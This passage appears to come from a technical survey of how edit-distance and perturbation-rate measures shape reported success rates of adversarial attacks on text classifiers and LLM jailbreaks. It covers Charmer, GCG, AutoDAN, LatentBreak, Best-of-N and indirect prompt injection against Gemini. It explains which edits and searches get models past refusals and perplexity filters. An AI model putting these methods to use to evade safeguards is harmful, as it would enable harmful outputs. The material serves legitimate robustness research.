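The two measures ranked some attacks in opposite orders. TextFooler had a rate of 11% and an average edit distance of 14.1, while BAE, another word-level attack, had a rate of 68% and an average distance of 5.4. BAE can insert words as well as replace them, and position matching would explain the reversed order. Putting "Please" in front of the baking request adds one word, but position matching counts all nine original words as changed. The paper doesn't state how it paired the words or whether its edit distance counts characters, so this explanation is a guess.

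Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, used the rate to filter examples for their benchmark, AdvGLUE. It consists of altered versions of five language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive or whether two questions mean the same thing. They discarded any example from a word-level attack if its rate was above 15%. For attacks that rewrite sentences, they used a semantic-similarity score instead. Human annotators then checked the remaining examples.

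Wang and colleagues report that about 60–80% of examples failed the automatic filters because their word-modification rate was too high or they didn't also fool other models. They don't separate the two reasons, so it is unclear how many examples the 15% rule removed.

The counting rule affects which examples pass the 15% filter. In one example from Wang and colleagues, an attack inserted a space into "huge", the fourth word of a 16-word sentence, to make "hu ge". If the typo counts as one changed word, the rate is 6%. Word-level edit distance gives 2/16, or 12.5%, because one word changes and another is added. Position matching gives 13/16, or 81%, because "huge" changes and the 12 later words each move one place to the right. The example is in the benchmark, so the filter can't have relied on plain position matching of words separated by spaces.

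### Percentage limits on short requests

An attacker can't change less than one word, so a percentage limit can rule out every change to a short text. AdvGLUE's 15% limit allows no changes to a six-word request, because changing one word would modify 17% of it. A request needs at least seven words to allow one change, 14 to allow two and 20 to allow three.

The filter allows one changed word in the nine-word baking request. Replacing "bake" with "buy" changes 11% of the words and passes, although it alters what the person is asking for. Two misspellings that any reader could correct would fail, because they change 22% of the words.

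Other limits are looser. *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021) counts an attack as failed if the rate exceeds 25%, which would allow two changes in nine words. Its experiments use only inputs with lengths from 10 to 100, to keep running times manageable. If length is measured in words, the baking request would have been too short to include.

TextAttack's check on perturbed words also rounds the permitted number up. Fifteen percent of the nine words in the baking request is 1.35, so a paper that applies a 15% limit with this code allows two changes, for an actual rate of 22%. That is twice as many changes as AdvGLUE allows.

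A separate limit in TextAttack lets the user set a minimum number of changes to allow, whatever the percentage. Its documentation explains that a percentage limit "might not make sense for very short text". In its example, a 10% limit allows two changes in a 20-word text, but a minimum of four raises the actual limit to 20%.

### Perturbation rate in recent attacks on classifiers

Recent papers on classifier attacks often call the measure "perturbation rate". Many of them study attackers who see only a classifier's label and can send only a limited number of queries. In this setting, a low rate is a goal of the search as well as a reported result. *TextHoaxer*, an attack from 2022, restricts the number of perturbed words in its optimisation objective.

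Liang and colleagues use a limit that varies with the text. PivotAttack skips any candidate with a perturbation rate above

h = min(h_max, h_base + B_rm/L),

where B_rm is the number of queries left and L is the number of words. They set h_base to 0.1. For a 150-word review with 60 queries left, the second term is 0.1 + 60/150, or 50%. It falls to 20% with 15 queries left and to 10% when none remain. For a nine-word text, nine remaining queries are enough to push it above 100%, so until the queries have nearly run out only h_max restrains the attack. The paper's list of settings includes no value for h_max.

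The variable limit made the attack more successful. With 100 queries against an older type of neural network, PivotAttack changed the label of 16.8% of Yelp reviews and 50.6% of short film reviews. With the limit fixed at 10%, these figures fell to 14.4% and 47.2%. The average perturbation rate stayed at 1.4% on Yelp and fell from 5.1% to 4.8% on the film reviews.

A fixed limit of 10% would allow no change in a nine-word text. Even with the variable limit, Liang and colleagues excluded sentences of ten tokens or fewer from one dataset because very short sentences didn't suit their perturbation budget. Their results therefore provide little evidence about inputs that short, which include many plainly worded harmful requests.

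Rates from texts of different lengths are also hard to compare. PivotAttack's average rate against BERT was 1.0% on Yelp reviews, which average 133 words, and 5.9% on film reviews, which average 18. Both rates correspond to roughly one changed word.

A low word-modification rate can also reflect a weak classifier. PivotAttack changed a small Gemma 3 model's answers on 88.7% of Yahoo questions with an average rate of 1.0%. But the model had not been trained for this task, and it had sorted only 19.6% of the unaltered questions into the correct topic out of ten. The few answers it got right may have been easy to change.

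In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) include the rate in the quality score that guides their attack, but they don't give a formula for the rate. The attack starts from a heavily altered text that already fools the classifier and then looks for a less altered one. The score gives 50% weight to how far the perturbation rate has fallen since that starting point, 25% to semantic similarity, 15% to grammar and 10% to perplexity. The researchers chose these weights by testing different settings.

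An attack that optimises a measure has an advantage when researchers judge attacks by the same measure. *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* acknowledges that its own attack has this advantage and adds four other measures for that reason. In *LBA*, all four automatic quality measures are also part of the score the attack optimises. Guo and colleagues also added evaluations by GPT-4o and human volunteers, which are more independent.

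The comparison also depends on the number of queries. On short film reviews, LBA changed 14.0% of words with 50 queries, while a rival called HQA-Attack changed 25.2%. With 150 queries, the rates were 12.1% and 14.4%, so LBA's lead was much smaller. The rate also varies with the target model. Against a version of GPT-4o, LBA changed 19.8% of words with 50 queries.

The two 2026 papers also report very different rates for the same earlier attack. Both tested TextHoaxer with 100 queries against BERT classifiers on the same collection of film reviews, but Liang and colleagues report a perturbation rate of 4.9% and Guo and colleagues report 16.9%. TextHoaxer also succeeded less often in the first paper, changing the label of 37.0% of texts, compared with 93.6% in the second. A strict limit on the perturbation rate in the first experiment would produce this pattern, since heavily altered texts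 would count as failures even if their labels changed. Differences between the two BERT classifiers or the sampled reviews could also contribute. Both perturbation rates are hard to interpret without the success rate and the limit that applied.

### Words compared with characters

Word-modification rate counts every changed word equally. Misspelling "sourdough" as "sourdugh" and replacing it with "rye" both change 11% of the words in the baking request. The character-level edit distance is 2% of the original's length for the misspelling and 19% for the replacement.

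The difference is largest when an attacker makes a small change to every word. The respelled request that begins "T311 m3 h0w" has a word-modification rate of 100%, but its character edits amount to only 35% of the original's length. For such changes, the character measure is closer to what a reader sees. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) uses it for that reason, giving the example of "call" written as "ca||". The word is still recognisable after these two edits, but in a word count the change is the same as replacing "call" with an unrelated word.

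For whole-word replacements, character distance depends largely on spelling. Changing "bake" to "buy" takes three edits and changing it to "prepare" takes five, although "prepare" is much closer in meaning to the original request. The word-modification rate is 11% for both.

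## How much jailbreaks change the request and how often they succeed

Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured edit distance and success rate for three attacks on three open-weight chat models from 2023. They tested the first 50 requests in AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. On two of the models, every attack succeeded on every request, although the average edit distance ranged from fewer than five characters to more than three thousand.

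### Three attacks compared by edit distance

Charmer, the researchers' own attack, edits single characters. GCG appends a string of symbols, and AutoDAN puts a long passage of ordinary prose before the request. The table gives each attack's success rate, followed by the mean Levenshtein distance in characters.

| Target model | Charmer | GCG | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 100% at 3.44 | 100% at 35.26 | 100% at 3,677 |
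| Guanaco 7B | 100% at 4.98 | 100% at 55.34 | 100% at 3,677 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 94% at 28.02 | 86% at 76.74 | 18% at 3,209.33 |

On Llama 2, the attack with the smallest changes succeeded most often and the one with the largest changes succeeded least often. But three attacks are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in much more than the size of their changes.

The distances also measure different things. Charmer adds one edit at a time, so its count estimates the fewest character edits needed for a jailbreak to succeed. The estimate may be too high, because such a search can miss a smaller set of edits that also works.

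The other two attacks don't minimize the change. In *LatentBreak*, Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025) ran GCG with its default 20-token string, which adds about the same amount to every prompt, however easy the model is to attack. AutoDAN's distance is 3,677 on both Vicuna and Guanaco because its hand-written starting text already worked without further search. The figure is in effect the length of that text.

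The number of edits also depends heavily on the model. A few typos were enough to jailbreak Vicuna and Guanaco, but usually not Llama 2. Charmer needed about eight times as many edits on Llama 2 as on Vicuna, and about 20 times as much computing time. In the 43-character baking request, the 3.44 edits for Vicuna would be 8% of the text, and the 28.02 edits for Llama 2 would be 65%.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues took their success test from the paper that introduced GCG. The test counts any response without a refusal phrase as harmful. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025) also used it in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*. They checked 80 responses by hand and found that the test had classified 74 of them correctly.

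That accuracy may not carry over to other attacks. The test also passes unhelpful responses, as it did for the translation attack that Nguyen and colleagues tried.

The test may overstate Charmer's success for two reasons. The attack chooses edits that make a compliant opening more likely, and an answer that opens compliantly will usually pass the test. Its edits can also change the words that specify what the request is about. Abad Rocamora and colleagues report semantic similarity for their attacks on classifiers but not for the jailbreaks, so it is unclear how many of the altered requests kept their original meaning.

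### The same number of edits with different results

Lin and colleagues tested a one-character change. Chat software wraps each user message in a template that marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The researchers added a space at the end of this template, just before the model starts its answer. The edit distance is 1 for the whole input and 0 for the request itself.

They ran 100 AdvBench requests with and without the space. The table shows seven of the 14 models they tested.

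| Target model | ASR with nothing added | ASR with one space added |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 100% |
| Guanaco 7B | 36% | 100% |
| Falcon 7B | 73% | 84% |
| Mistral 7B | 21% | 58% |
| Qwen2 72B | 0% | 37% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% |

The same edit raised the success rate by 97 percentage points on one model and had no effect on another. The attack's success rate on Falcon was 84%, but the model already failed the test on 73% of requests with nothing added (first column), so the edit raised the rate by only 11 points.

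The success rate also depended on which character was added. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was 0% with a space, 28% with the digit "1" and 33% with the letter "u". On GPT-3.5, it was 19% with nothing added, 15% with a space and 58% with "1".

Lin and colleagues attribute the effect of the space to the models' training data. Tokenizers usually join a space to the word after it, so a space is rarely its own token, and the lone spaces that do occur are usually followed by a number. A lone space may therefore lead a model to begin a numbered list instead of a refusal. The first token of several models' responses did change to a number when the space was added.

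The researchers also fine-tuned two copies of Vicuna on the same 1,000 instructions, but added a space to the examples for only one copy. The attack then succeeded on 23% of requests to that copy and 99% of requests to the other. This supports their explanation, although other punctuation marks still worked on the copy trained with the space.

An ordinary user of a chat website can't write in that part of the template, and Lin and colleagues present the space as a way to study models, not as a practical attack. They also found that other characters were more likely to produce gibberish, which counts as a success under the refusal-phrase test.

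The choice of edit also matters when an attacker replaces whole words. LatentBreak, the attack by Mura and colleagues, swaps words for near-synonyms and keeps a swap if it moves the model's internal representation of the prompt closer to that of harmless requests. A second language model checks that the prompt's intent is unchanged. For comparison, the researchers built a version called LogitBreak, which uses the same source of synonyms and the same intent check but selects swaps by how much they raise the probability that the model's response begins by complying.

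On 50 AdvBench requests, the success rates against Gemma 7B were 54% for LatentBreak, 8% for LogitBreak and 6% for the unaltered requests. Against Vicuna 13B, they were 72%, 30% and 24%. Mura and colleagues don't report how many words each version replaced, so LatentBreak may have replaced more. But both versions worked within the same limits, and a word-modification limit would have applied equally to them.

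### How much text the attacks add

Many papers report how much a prompt grows instead of its edit distance. Mura and colleagues compared prompts by token count. They used 159 requests from HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, and had a trained classifier judge whether the attacks succeeded. Their comparison includes the Simple Adaptive Attack (SAA), which combines a long fixed template with an optimised string. The table shows success rates for five of their 13 models, with the average prompt growth in brackets.

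| Target model | Unaltered | GCG | AutoDAN | SAA | LatentBreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 34.0% | 89.9% (+106%) | 89.3% (+4,679%) | 84.9% (+2,637%) | 74.8% (+6%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 32.7% (+106%) | 0.0% (+7,591%) | 57.9% (+2,729%) | 10.7% (+21%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0% | 1.9% (+127%) | 0.6% (+5,082%) | 91.2% (+2,768%) | 28.3% (+24%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.3% | 40.3% (+135%) | 78.6% (+4,781%) | 94.3% (+2,794%) | 54.7% (+33%) |
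| gpt-oss-20b | 0.6% | 0.0% (+131%) | 0.0% (+4,081%) | 0.0% (+2,809%) | 10.7% (+27%) |

Unlike the Charmer results for Llama 2, these results don't show that smaller changes work better, and prompt length alone explains little of the difference in success rates. SAA made prompts roughly 20 to 30 times as long and succeeded more often than LatentBreak on eight of the 13 models. LatentBreak did better on the other five, three of which had extra training against jailbreaks. AutoDAN produced the longest prompts but almost never worked on Llama 2 or Llama 3.

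LatentBreak had a clearer advantage at evading an automatic filter. When Mura and colleagues added a filter that blocks prompts containing a stretch of high perplexity, LatentBreak's success rate on Vicuna fell only from 74.8% to 66.7%. The rates for GCG and AutoDAN fell to zero, and the rate for SAA fell to 3.1%.

In one of the paper's examples, the highest perplexity in any ten-token stretch was 85 for the original request, 127 for LatentBreak's version and 968 for the version by PAIR, which has a language model rephrase the request. It was about 324,000 for GCG's version and 1.28 million for AutoDAN's.

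Growth in length is a poor measure of how much of the request changed. "Show me how to make sourdough bread at home" has as many words and characters as the baking request, so its growth is zero, but it differs by five character edits and 22% of the words. The published examples of LatentBreak vary widely in how much of the request they change. One prompt for Vicuna replaces one word out of twelve, while one for Llama 2 keeps only five of the original fifteen.

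Takemoto (2024), in *All in How You Ask for It*, counted how many words rewriting adds. His attack has the target model rephrase a question in milder terms. He compared it with PAIR on 390 questions that OpenAI's usage policy prohibits, allowing each attack up to 25 attempts.

| Target model | Takemoto's attack: ASR | Mean words added | PAIR: ASR | Mean words added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 81.0% | 2.5 | 72.8% | 20.1 |
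| GPT-4 | 85.4% | 7.9 | 84.6% | 41.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 83.3% | 19.8 | 84.1% | 38.1 |

PAIR's longer prompts did not clearly succeed more often. The difference in word count is only the minimum number of word edits. The rewrite about "a naturally leavened loaf" is five words longer than the baking request and keeps none of its words, while adding "in plain English" to the end makes the request three words longer and keeps them all. Takemoto's attack could therefore have replaced most of a question while making it only two or three words longer.

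The amount of text the same attack adds can also vary widely between experiments. In the tests by Mura and colleagues, PAIR's prompts for Vicuna were about six times as long as the originals, at 124 tokens instead of 20. Takemoto had each target model rewrite the requests for PAIR, while Mura and colleagues used results in which a separate model, Mixtral, rewrote them. The two studies also used different requests.

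### The number of attempts

Some attacks succeed mainly through repetition. Best-of-N jailbreaking makes random changes to a request, such as capitalizing letters, scrambling words and replacing characters, and sends one variant after another until the model answers. *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites the method's original success rates of 89% on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 variants per request.

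They repeated the experiment on Llama 3 8B with 5,000 variants of each of 159 HarmBench requests. Of the 795,000 variants, 26,946 (3.4%) succeeded. For speed and cost, they had Llama 3 8B judge its own responses, which seemed reasonable to them when they looked through the results.

A low success rate per variant can still give a high ASR. If every variant had an independent 3.4% chance of success, about half of all requests would succeed within 20 variants and about 97% within 100. In practice, some requests are much easier than others. The total of 26,946 successes is compatible with an ASR anywhere from about 4%, if they all came from six requests that the model answered nearly every time, to 100%, if they were spread over all 159 requests.

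Armstrong and colleagues used the same noise setting for all variants, so the 3.4% that succeeded came from the same distribution of changes as the failures. A perturbation budget would not have distinguished them in advance. The position of the noise may have mattered, and so may the randomness in the model's answers. Sending each unaltered request 5,000 times would show how much the noise contributed beyond repetition. Nguyen and colleagues had successes with unaltered requests, which suggests that repetition alone could account for some of the successes here.

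Takemoto ran a control of this kind, sending each unaltered question up to 25 times and counting a success if the model answered directly at least once. The success rate was 34.4% on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 55.9% on Gemini Pro. These figures are high partly because the models rarely refuse some categories of question. For example, GPT-3.5 answered 96.7% of the political lobbying questions without any attack.

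The effect of rewriting is clearer in the illegal activity category. On GPT-3.5, the unaltered questions never succeeded in 25 attempts, while Takemoto's attack succeeded on 60.0% of the questions and PAIR on 26.7%. Repetition alone therefore doesn't explain the attacks' success in this category.

### Whether a larger change helps

The results for Charmer and the single space suggest that a jailbreak needs very little change. More change may work better, as long as the model can still understand the request, because, as *Jailbroken* explains, unusual wording can fall outside a model's safety training. On this view, because Charmer is built to find a small change, its edit counts show how little can be enough but not how much would work best.

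In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Google DeepMind researchers adapted Best-of-N to instructions hidden in data that an AI assistant reads. The instructions were meant to make Gemini 2.0 send out private information. The researchers randomly removed vowels and changed the case of letters, keeping the best version found so far. Over 100 queries, the success rate rose from 8% to 44% on the prompts used for the search and from 4% to 32% on separate prompts.

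They also shuffled the order of the words, which made the attack much less successful. They attribute this to the model no longer understanding the instructions, but the report gives no figures for the shuffled versions. An injected instruction differs from a jailbreak because the user hasn't asked for the harmful action, but both fail if the model can't work out what the attacker wants.

Edit distance is a poor guide to whether a model can recover a request. Switching the case of every letter in the baking request takes 35 edits and leaves it easy to read, while the three edits that change "bake" to "buy" turn it into a different request.

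Armstrong and colleagues reason that if a model must understand an altered prompt well enough to give a harmful answer, a second model should be able to understand it well enough to block it. They used Llama 3 8B to assess prompts instead of answering them, and it blocked 99.8% of a sample of 1,000 variants that had succeeded against the same model. This suggests that the requests remained recognisable. However, the assessor was also told to look for signs of a jailbreak attempt, so it may have blocked prompts for their strange capitals and spelling alone.

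Mura and colleagues offer some direct evidence that longer additions make jailbreaks more successful. They optimised text to put before 50 AdvBench requests and found that, for a fixed number of search steps, success on Mistral 7B increased with the length of this text. But a longer text also has more tokens for the search to choose, so the gain may come from the extra options rather than the greater edit distance.

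Takemoto's attack can rewrite the same text repeatedly or start again from a fresh paraphrase of the original question. Doing more of either raised the success rate, but fresh starts helped more. He attributes the difference to the fact that each further rewrite can move the text away from its original meaning.

These results are compatible with a success rate that first rises with the size of the change, then falls as the model becomes unable to recover the request. None of the experiments tests this directly. A direct test would vary only the number of edits and keep the kind of edit, the number of attempts and the judge the same. The number of edits that works best would probably differ between kinds of edit, since a model can recover a request after many changes of case but not after many changes of word order.

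### Comparing results across tables

A mean edit distance usually covers only the successful prompts. AutoDAN's mean on Llama 2, for example, is 3,209.33. This can't be the mean for all 50 prompts, because dividing a whole number of edits by 50 never gives a decimal of .33. A total of 28,884 edits over nine successes, or 18% of the prompts, does give this mean.

Leaving failures out of the mean edit distance can make a weaker attack look more precise. If five requests need two edits each and another five need 20 each, an attack that succeeds on all ten has a mean distance of 11, while one that succeeds only on the easier five has a mean of 2.

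Averaging edits over successful attacks alone can make a weaker attack appear to need fewer edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues observed this in one of their classifier experiments. A faster version of Charmer averaged 1.36 edits and succeeded on 89.6% of texts, while the full version averaged 1.55 edits and succeeded on 97.0%. They attribute the faster version's lower average to its failures on hard examples. Takemoto avoided the problem by counting added words only for questions on which both attacks had succeeded. Another solution is to report the share of all attempted requests on which an attack succeeds within one, five, ten or more edits.

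Comparing attacks by success rate alone can miss most of the difference between them, because the number of queries also varies widely, even within the same table. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, it ranges from 270 to 250,375. In one scenario, TAP, an attack that extends PAIR, succeeded 99.6% of the time after 1,080 queries, while a search method succeeded 10.0% of the time after 250,375.

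Results for the same attack and model also vary between papers. Against Llama 2 7B, GCG succeeded on 86% of requests in the Charmer comparison and 32.7% in the LatentBreak comparison. The two comparisons used different requests and judges, and the stricter judge in the LatentBreak comparison may account for much of the gap. Mura and colleagues also tried a second judge, based on GPT-4, on the same model. GCG's success rate was almost unchanged at 32.3%, but SAA's fell from 57.9% to 45.1%.

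Figures can disagree even within one paper. Mura and colleagues report LatentBreak's success rate on Llama 3 8B as 28.3% in one table and 19.5% in another. They also report that prompts for Llama 3.2 3B grew by 112%, but the average token counts they give rose from 16.5 to 19.4, an increase of 18%.

A prompt's success rate also goes out of date as developers update their models, while its edit distance stays the same. Takemoto ran the same hand-written jailbreak prompts against three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5. The prompts succeeded on 77.2% of questions with the March version, 66.1% with June's and 51.3% with November's. His own attack, which generates new prompts for each version, stayed above 80%.

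Charmer's average of 3.44 edits comes from attacks on Vicuna 7B, a small model from 2023, so it is weak evidence about later models. In tests by Mura and colleagues on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, GCG, AutoDAN and SAA failed on every request, and LatentBreak succeeded on about one in ten.

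## Edit measures as limits, filters and parts of a score

Researchers use edit distance to describe finished attacks, and also to decide which prompts an attack may try, which prompt it outputs and which successes count. These choices can shift a success rate by tens of percentage points and change which of two attacks looks better.

Let x be the original request, x′ an altered version and d(x, x′) the distance between them. J(x′) is a score for how well x′ works, such as a judge's rating of the model's answer, and t is the score that counts as success. S(x, x′) is a similarity that falls as the distance grows, such as 1 − d/max(|x|, |x′|).

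| Use of the distance | Formula |
|---|---|
| Hard limit | Maximise J(x′) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ k |
| Minimisation | Minimise d(x, x′) subject to J(x′) ≥ t |
| Filter | Run the attack with no limit, then count x′ only if J(x′) ≥ t and d(x, x′) ≤ k |
| Weighted score | Maximise w × J(x′) + (1 − w) × S(x, x′), with w between 0 and 1 |

Charmer, which adds one edit at a time until the attack works, is an example of minimisation, and AdvGLUE's 15% rule is a filter.

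### Success rate at each edit limit

A trade-off curve plots the success rate against the amount of change allowed. Let d\*(x) be the smallest distance at which any altered version of x succeeds. Under a hard limit of k edits, a perfect search succeeds on every request with d\*(x) ≤ k and on no others, so

ASR(k) = share of requests with d\*(x) ≤ k.

The curve never falls as k grows. Minimisation finds d\*(x), so one run gives the whole curve, while a hard limit needs a new search for each k. Real searches are imperfect, so the two methods may give different curves.

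A filter usually gives a lower curve, because the attack wasn't looking for small changes when it produced its prompts. Suppose an attack runs on five requests with these results:

| Request | Fewest edits that work | Edits in the attack's output |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 9 |
| D | 8 | 12 |
| E | No version works | Attack fails |

With k = 4, a perfect search under a hard limit succeeds on A, B and C, or 60% of the requests. The filter keeps only A and B, or 40%. Request C fails the filter because the attack stopped at a version with nine edits, even though one with four exists. With k = 10, the rates are 80% for the hard limit and 60% for the filter.

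A filtered success rate is therefore a lower bound on the rate an attacker could achieve by searching within the limit from the start. Measuring how well a model withstands changes of up to four edits requires the success rate from that limited search.

### Why a weighted sum can skip good compromises

A search that uses a weighted score produces one prompt for each choice of w. To trace a trade-off curve, a researcher has to repeat the search with different weights, and may still miss some of the best compromises.

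Take a 100-character request and three altered versions of the same length. The judge's scores are invented for the example.

| Edits | S | J | 0.4J + 0.6S | 0.6J + 0.4S | 0.84J + 0.16S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.40 | **0.70** | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 60 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 80 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.48 | **0.62** | **0.79** |

None of the three versions is worse than another on both measures, so all three are Pareto-optimal. The version with 60 edits is the best choice for anyone who can accept 60 edits but not 80, and a hard limit of 60 would select it.

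However, it does not win at any weight w, because it beats the version with 80 edits only if w is below 0.5 and the version with 10 edits only if w is above 0.625.

On a chart of J against S, all points with the same weighted score lie on a straight line. The highest-scoring point is the last one the line touches as it moves outwards. Changing w tilts the line, but at any tilt, a point in a dent between two others scores lower than at least one of them, so it is never selected.

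Skipping the 60-edit version is a loss if each prompt has to stay within the limit on its own, but not if only averages count. An attacker with many similar requests could use the 80-edit version for 60% of them and the 10-edit version for the rest. The average J would be 0.70, the same as for the 60-edit version, and the average S would be 0.48 instead of 0.40.

Other combined scores don't measure success. *The Art of the Jailbreak* combines its scores for similarity and overt harm into one number, which is highest for prompts that stay close to the original request but look harmless. It calls a prompt optimal if this number is in the top band, 0.377 to 0.471. Neither score measures whether the target model answers, so the model could still refuse an "optimal" prompt.

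### Edit distance inside an attack's objective

An attack can also use edit distance to guide its search. *Can LLMs Deeply Detect Complex Malicious Queries?* (Shang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) combines limits, minimisation and a weighted score in one method. The attack leaves the harmful request unchanged and pairs it with an altered harmless sentence. The edit distance is between the harmless sentence and its altered version, so it doesn't measure any change to the request.

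In this method, Shang and colleagues try to change a sentence's grammatical structure as much as possible while changing its text as little as possible. They measure both changes with Levenshtein distance. For the structure, they write each sentence's syntax tree, a diagram of its grammar, as a string and count the edits between the two strings. This count must exceed one threshold, and the edit distance between the sentences themselves must stay below another.

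These two aims can conflict, and the thresholds alone don't determine which of several acceptable sentences is best. The search algorithm therefore uses a weighted score:

F = w₁ × R_OB + w₂ × (1 − R_L).

R_OB is the structural distance divided by the length of the longer tree string, and R_L is the text distance divided by the length of the longer sentence. With both weights at 0.5, an unaltered sentence scores 0.5 because it receives the full score for unchanged text. An alteration raises the score only if it changes a larger share of the tree string than of the text.

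Shang and colleagues keep the edit distance small here to prevent the model from adding irrelevant material about the harmless sentence to its answer, not for stealth. They reason that a sentence with much the same words will produce less of this material.

### PromptAttack's filter

*An LLM Can Fool Itself* (Xu, Kong and colleagues, 2023) reports success rates with and without a filter, so readers can see the filter's effect. The paper's attack, PromptAttack, targets classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. It succeeds when the model gives a wrong label, whether or not the answer is harmful.

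PromptAttack gives the model a sentence with its correct label and asks it to alter the sentence so that it will misclassify the result. There are nine kinds of alteration. Some have limits, such as changing at most two letters or replacing at most two words with synonyms, while others allow the model to paraphrase the whole sentence. The model may not follow these instructions, so a filter checks the result:

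g(x, x′) = x′ if h_word ≤ τ₁ and h_BERT ≥ τ₂, and x otherwise.

Here h_word is the word-modification rate and h_BERT is the BERTScore, a measure of semantic similarity. If either test fails, the filter restores the original sentence. The attack then counts as a failure, because the success rate covers only sentences that the model originally classified correctly.

BERTScore uses the language model RoBERTa to turn each word into a vector. For each word in the original, it finds the word in the altered text with the most similar vector, then averages these similarities to get p. It does the same for each word in the altered text to get q. The score is 2pq/(p + q), which is high only if p and q are both high.

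Xu and colleagues set the word-modification limit τ₁ to 15% for changes to characters and words, and removed it for changes to whole sentences. A paraphrase may change most of the words, so a 15% limit would reject nearly all paraphrases. The BERTScore threshold τ₂ varied by task, from 0.924 for deciding whether two questions mean the same to 0.938 for deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

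The table shows the average success rate over six test sets, first without the filter and then with it. AdvGLUE++ is a collection of altered sentences that other researchers had made by attacking open models. The last column shows results for a version of PromptAttack whose instructions include five examples of the alteration.

| Target model | AdvGLUE++ | PromptAttack | PromptAttack with examples |
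|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 40.4% → 9.8% | 71.7% → 50.8% | 72.6% → 40.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 46.6% → 10.4% | 82.3% → 63.2% | 83.2% → 61.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 39.2% → 6.6% | 59.9% → 42.5% | 59.2% → 48.3% |

Without the filter, the two versions of PromptAttack are within about one percentage point of each other on every model, but with it, the version with examples is almost 11 points behind on Llama 2 7B and almost 6 points ahead on GPT-3.5. Xu and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B had copied the layout of the examples, producing two sentences joined by an arrow, and the filter rejected many of these outputs.

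Xu and colleagues applied the 15% rule but no BERTScore threshold to AdvGLUE++, so the results for it show the effect of a word limit by itself. The rule removed more than three quarters of the successes on each model.

The filters also make the comparison between the attacks uneven. PromptAttack's examples had to pass a BERTScore test that AdvGLUE++'s didn't, but its paraphrases were exempt from the limit on changed words. The original AdvGLUE benchmark was not filtered again, on the grounds that its makers had already filtered it. Yet the BERTScore threshold for each task was the average score of AdvGLUE's examples, so some of them must fall below it.

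A fairer comparison drops the word limit and applies the same BERTScore threshold to every attack. When the task was matching questions to answers and the threshold was 0.95, PromptAttack with examples succeeded on almost 48% of sentences against GPT-3.5, while AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ each succeeded on fewer than 10%. When the task was deciding whether one sentence follows from another, AdvGLUE++ succeeded more often than PromptAttack at thresholds of 0.85 or lower.

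Xu and colleagues call success rates without the filter meaningless, because altered texts with a BERTScore below 0.85 often no longer meant the same thing as the originals. If an altered review really is positive, a model that labels it positive is correct. But the unfiltered rate still helps to explain a low result. On Llama 2 7B, the version with examples fooled the model as often as the other version and fell behind only after filtering.

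PromptAttack also minimises change, in a limited way. It tries all nine alterations and, if several succeed, outputs the one with the highest BERTScore. Trying all nine accounts for much of its success. Against GPT-3.5, no single alteration without examples averaged more than 14.6%, but the best of nine reached 42.5%. Filtering after the choice could discard a sentence that has a usable alteration, because the successful alteration with the highest BERTScore might break the word limit while another passes both tests.

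### The scoring rule in CLAS 2024

A competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference ranked jailbreaks by a weighted score. In its jailbreaking track, participants tried to draw harmful outputs from models with safeguards (Xiang, Zeng and colleagues, *CLAS 2024*, 2024). *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2025), a later study that used the track's data, reports 100 harmful requests and a judge that rated answers from 1 to 5.

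The competition also had a hard limit, which Zhen Xiang, one of the organisers, explained to participants in *ABout track I evaluation* (Xiang, 2024). A prompt would score zero if it contained more than 100 injected tokens, as counted by the tokenizer of Gemma-2B, one of the two target models. AutoDAN's passages of more than 3,000 characters would almost certainly have exceeded this limit.

A limit of this kind gives no reward for staying well below it. One team reported that its prompts added about 93 tokens on average. It suspected a counting error because its results for Gemma-2B were about 0.16 times its stealthiness score, which is what they would be if every jailbreak score were zero. If that was the cause, a prompt over the limit lost its jailbreak points but kept its stealthiness points.

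Xiang gives the formula for the total in *About Track I Evaluation* (Xiang, 2024):

total = 0.84 × jailbreak score + 0.16 × stealthiness score.

An increase of 0.10 in the jailbreak score adds 0.084 to the total. A team would have to raise its stealthiness score by 0.525 (0.084/0.16) to gain as much. Even raising stealthiness from 0 to 1 offsets a loss of only 0.19 in the jailbreak score. Teams therefore had good reason to pursue the jailbreak score first and add stealthiness where doing so reduced that score only slightly.

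The meaning of the jailbreak score changed during the competition. At first it came entirely from a judge model. Near the end of the testing phase, the organisers made half of it depend on whether the answer contained refusal keywords, because some teams had designed their attacks to suppress such words. The new formula was

total = 0.84 × (0.5 × keyword score + 0.5 × judge score) + 0.16 × stealthiness score.

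An increase of 0.10 in the judge's score now added only as much to the total as an increase of 0.2625 in stealthiness. A full keyword score added 0.42 to the total, more than two and a half times what perfect stealthiness could add. One participant objected that his team had already changed its strategy in response to the earlier scores.

Teams also had trouble interpreting their results, because the leaderboard showed only the total score for each model. The organisers confirmed this in *Evaluation Pipeline for Jailbreaking Track in Testing Phase* (Avinaash Anand K., 2024). A total of 0.42 could come from a jailbreak score of 0.50 with no stealthiness, a jailbreak score of 0.31 with perfect stealthiness, or a combination in between.

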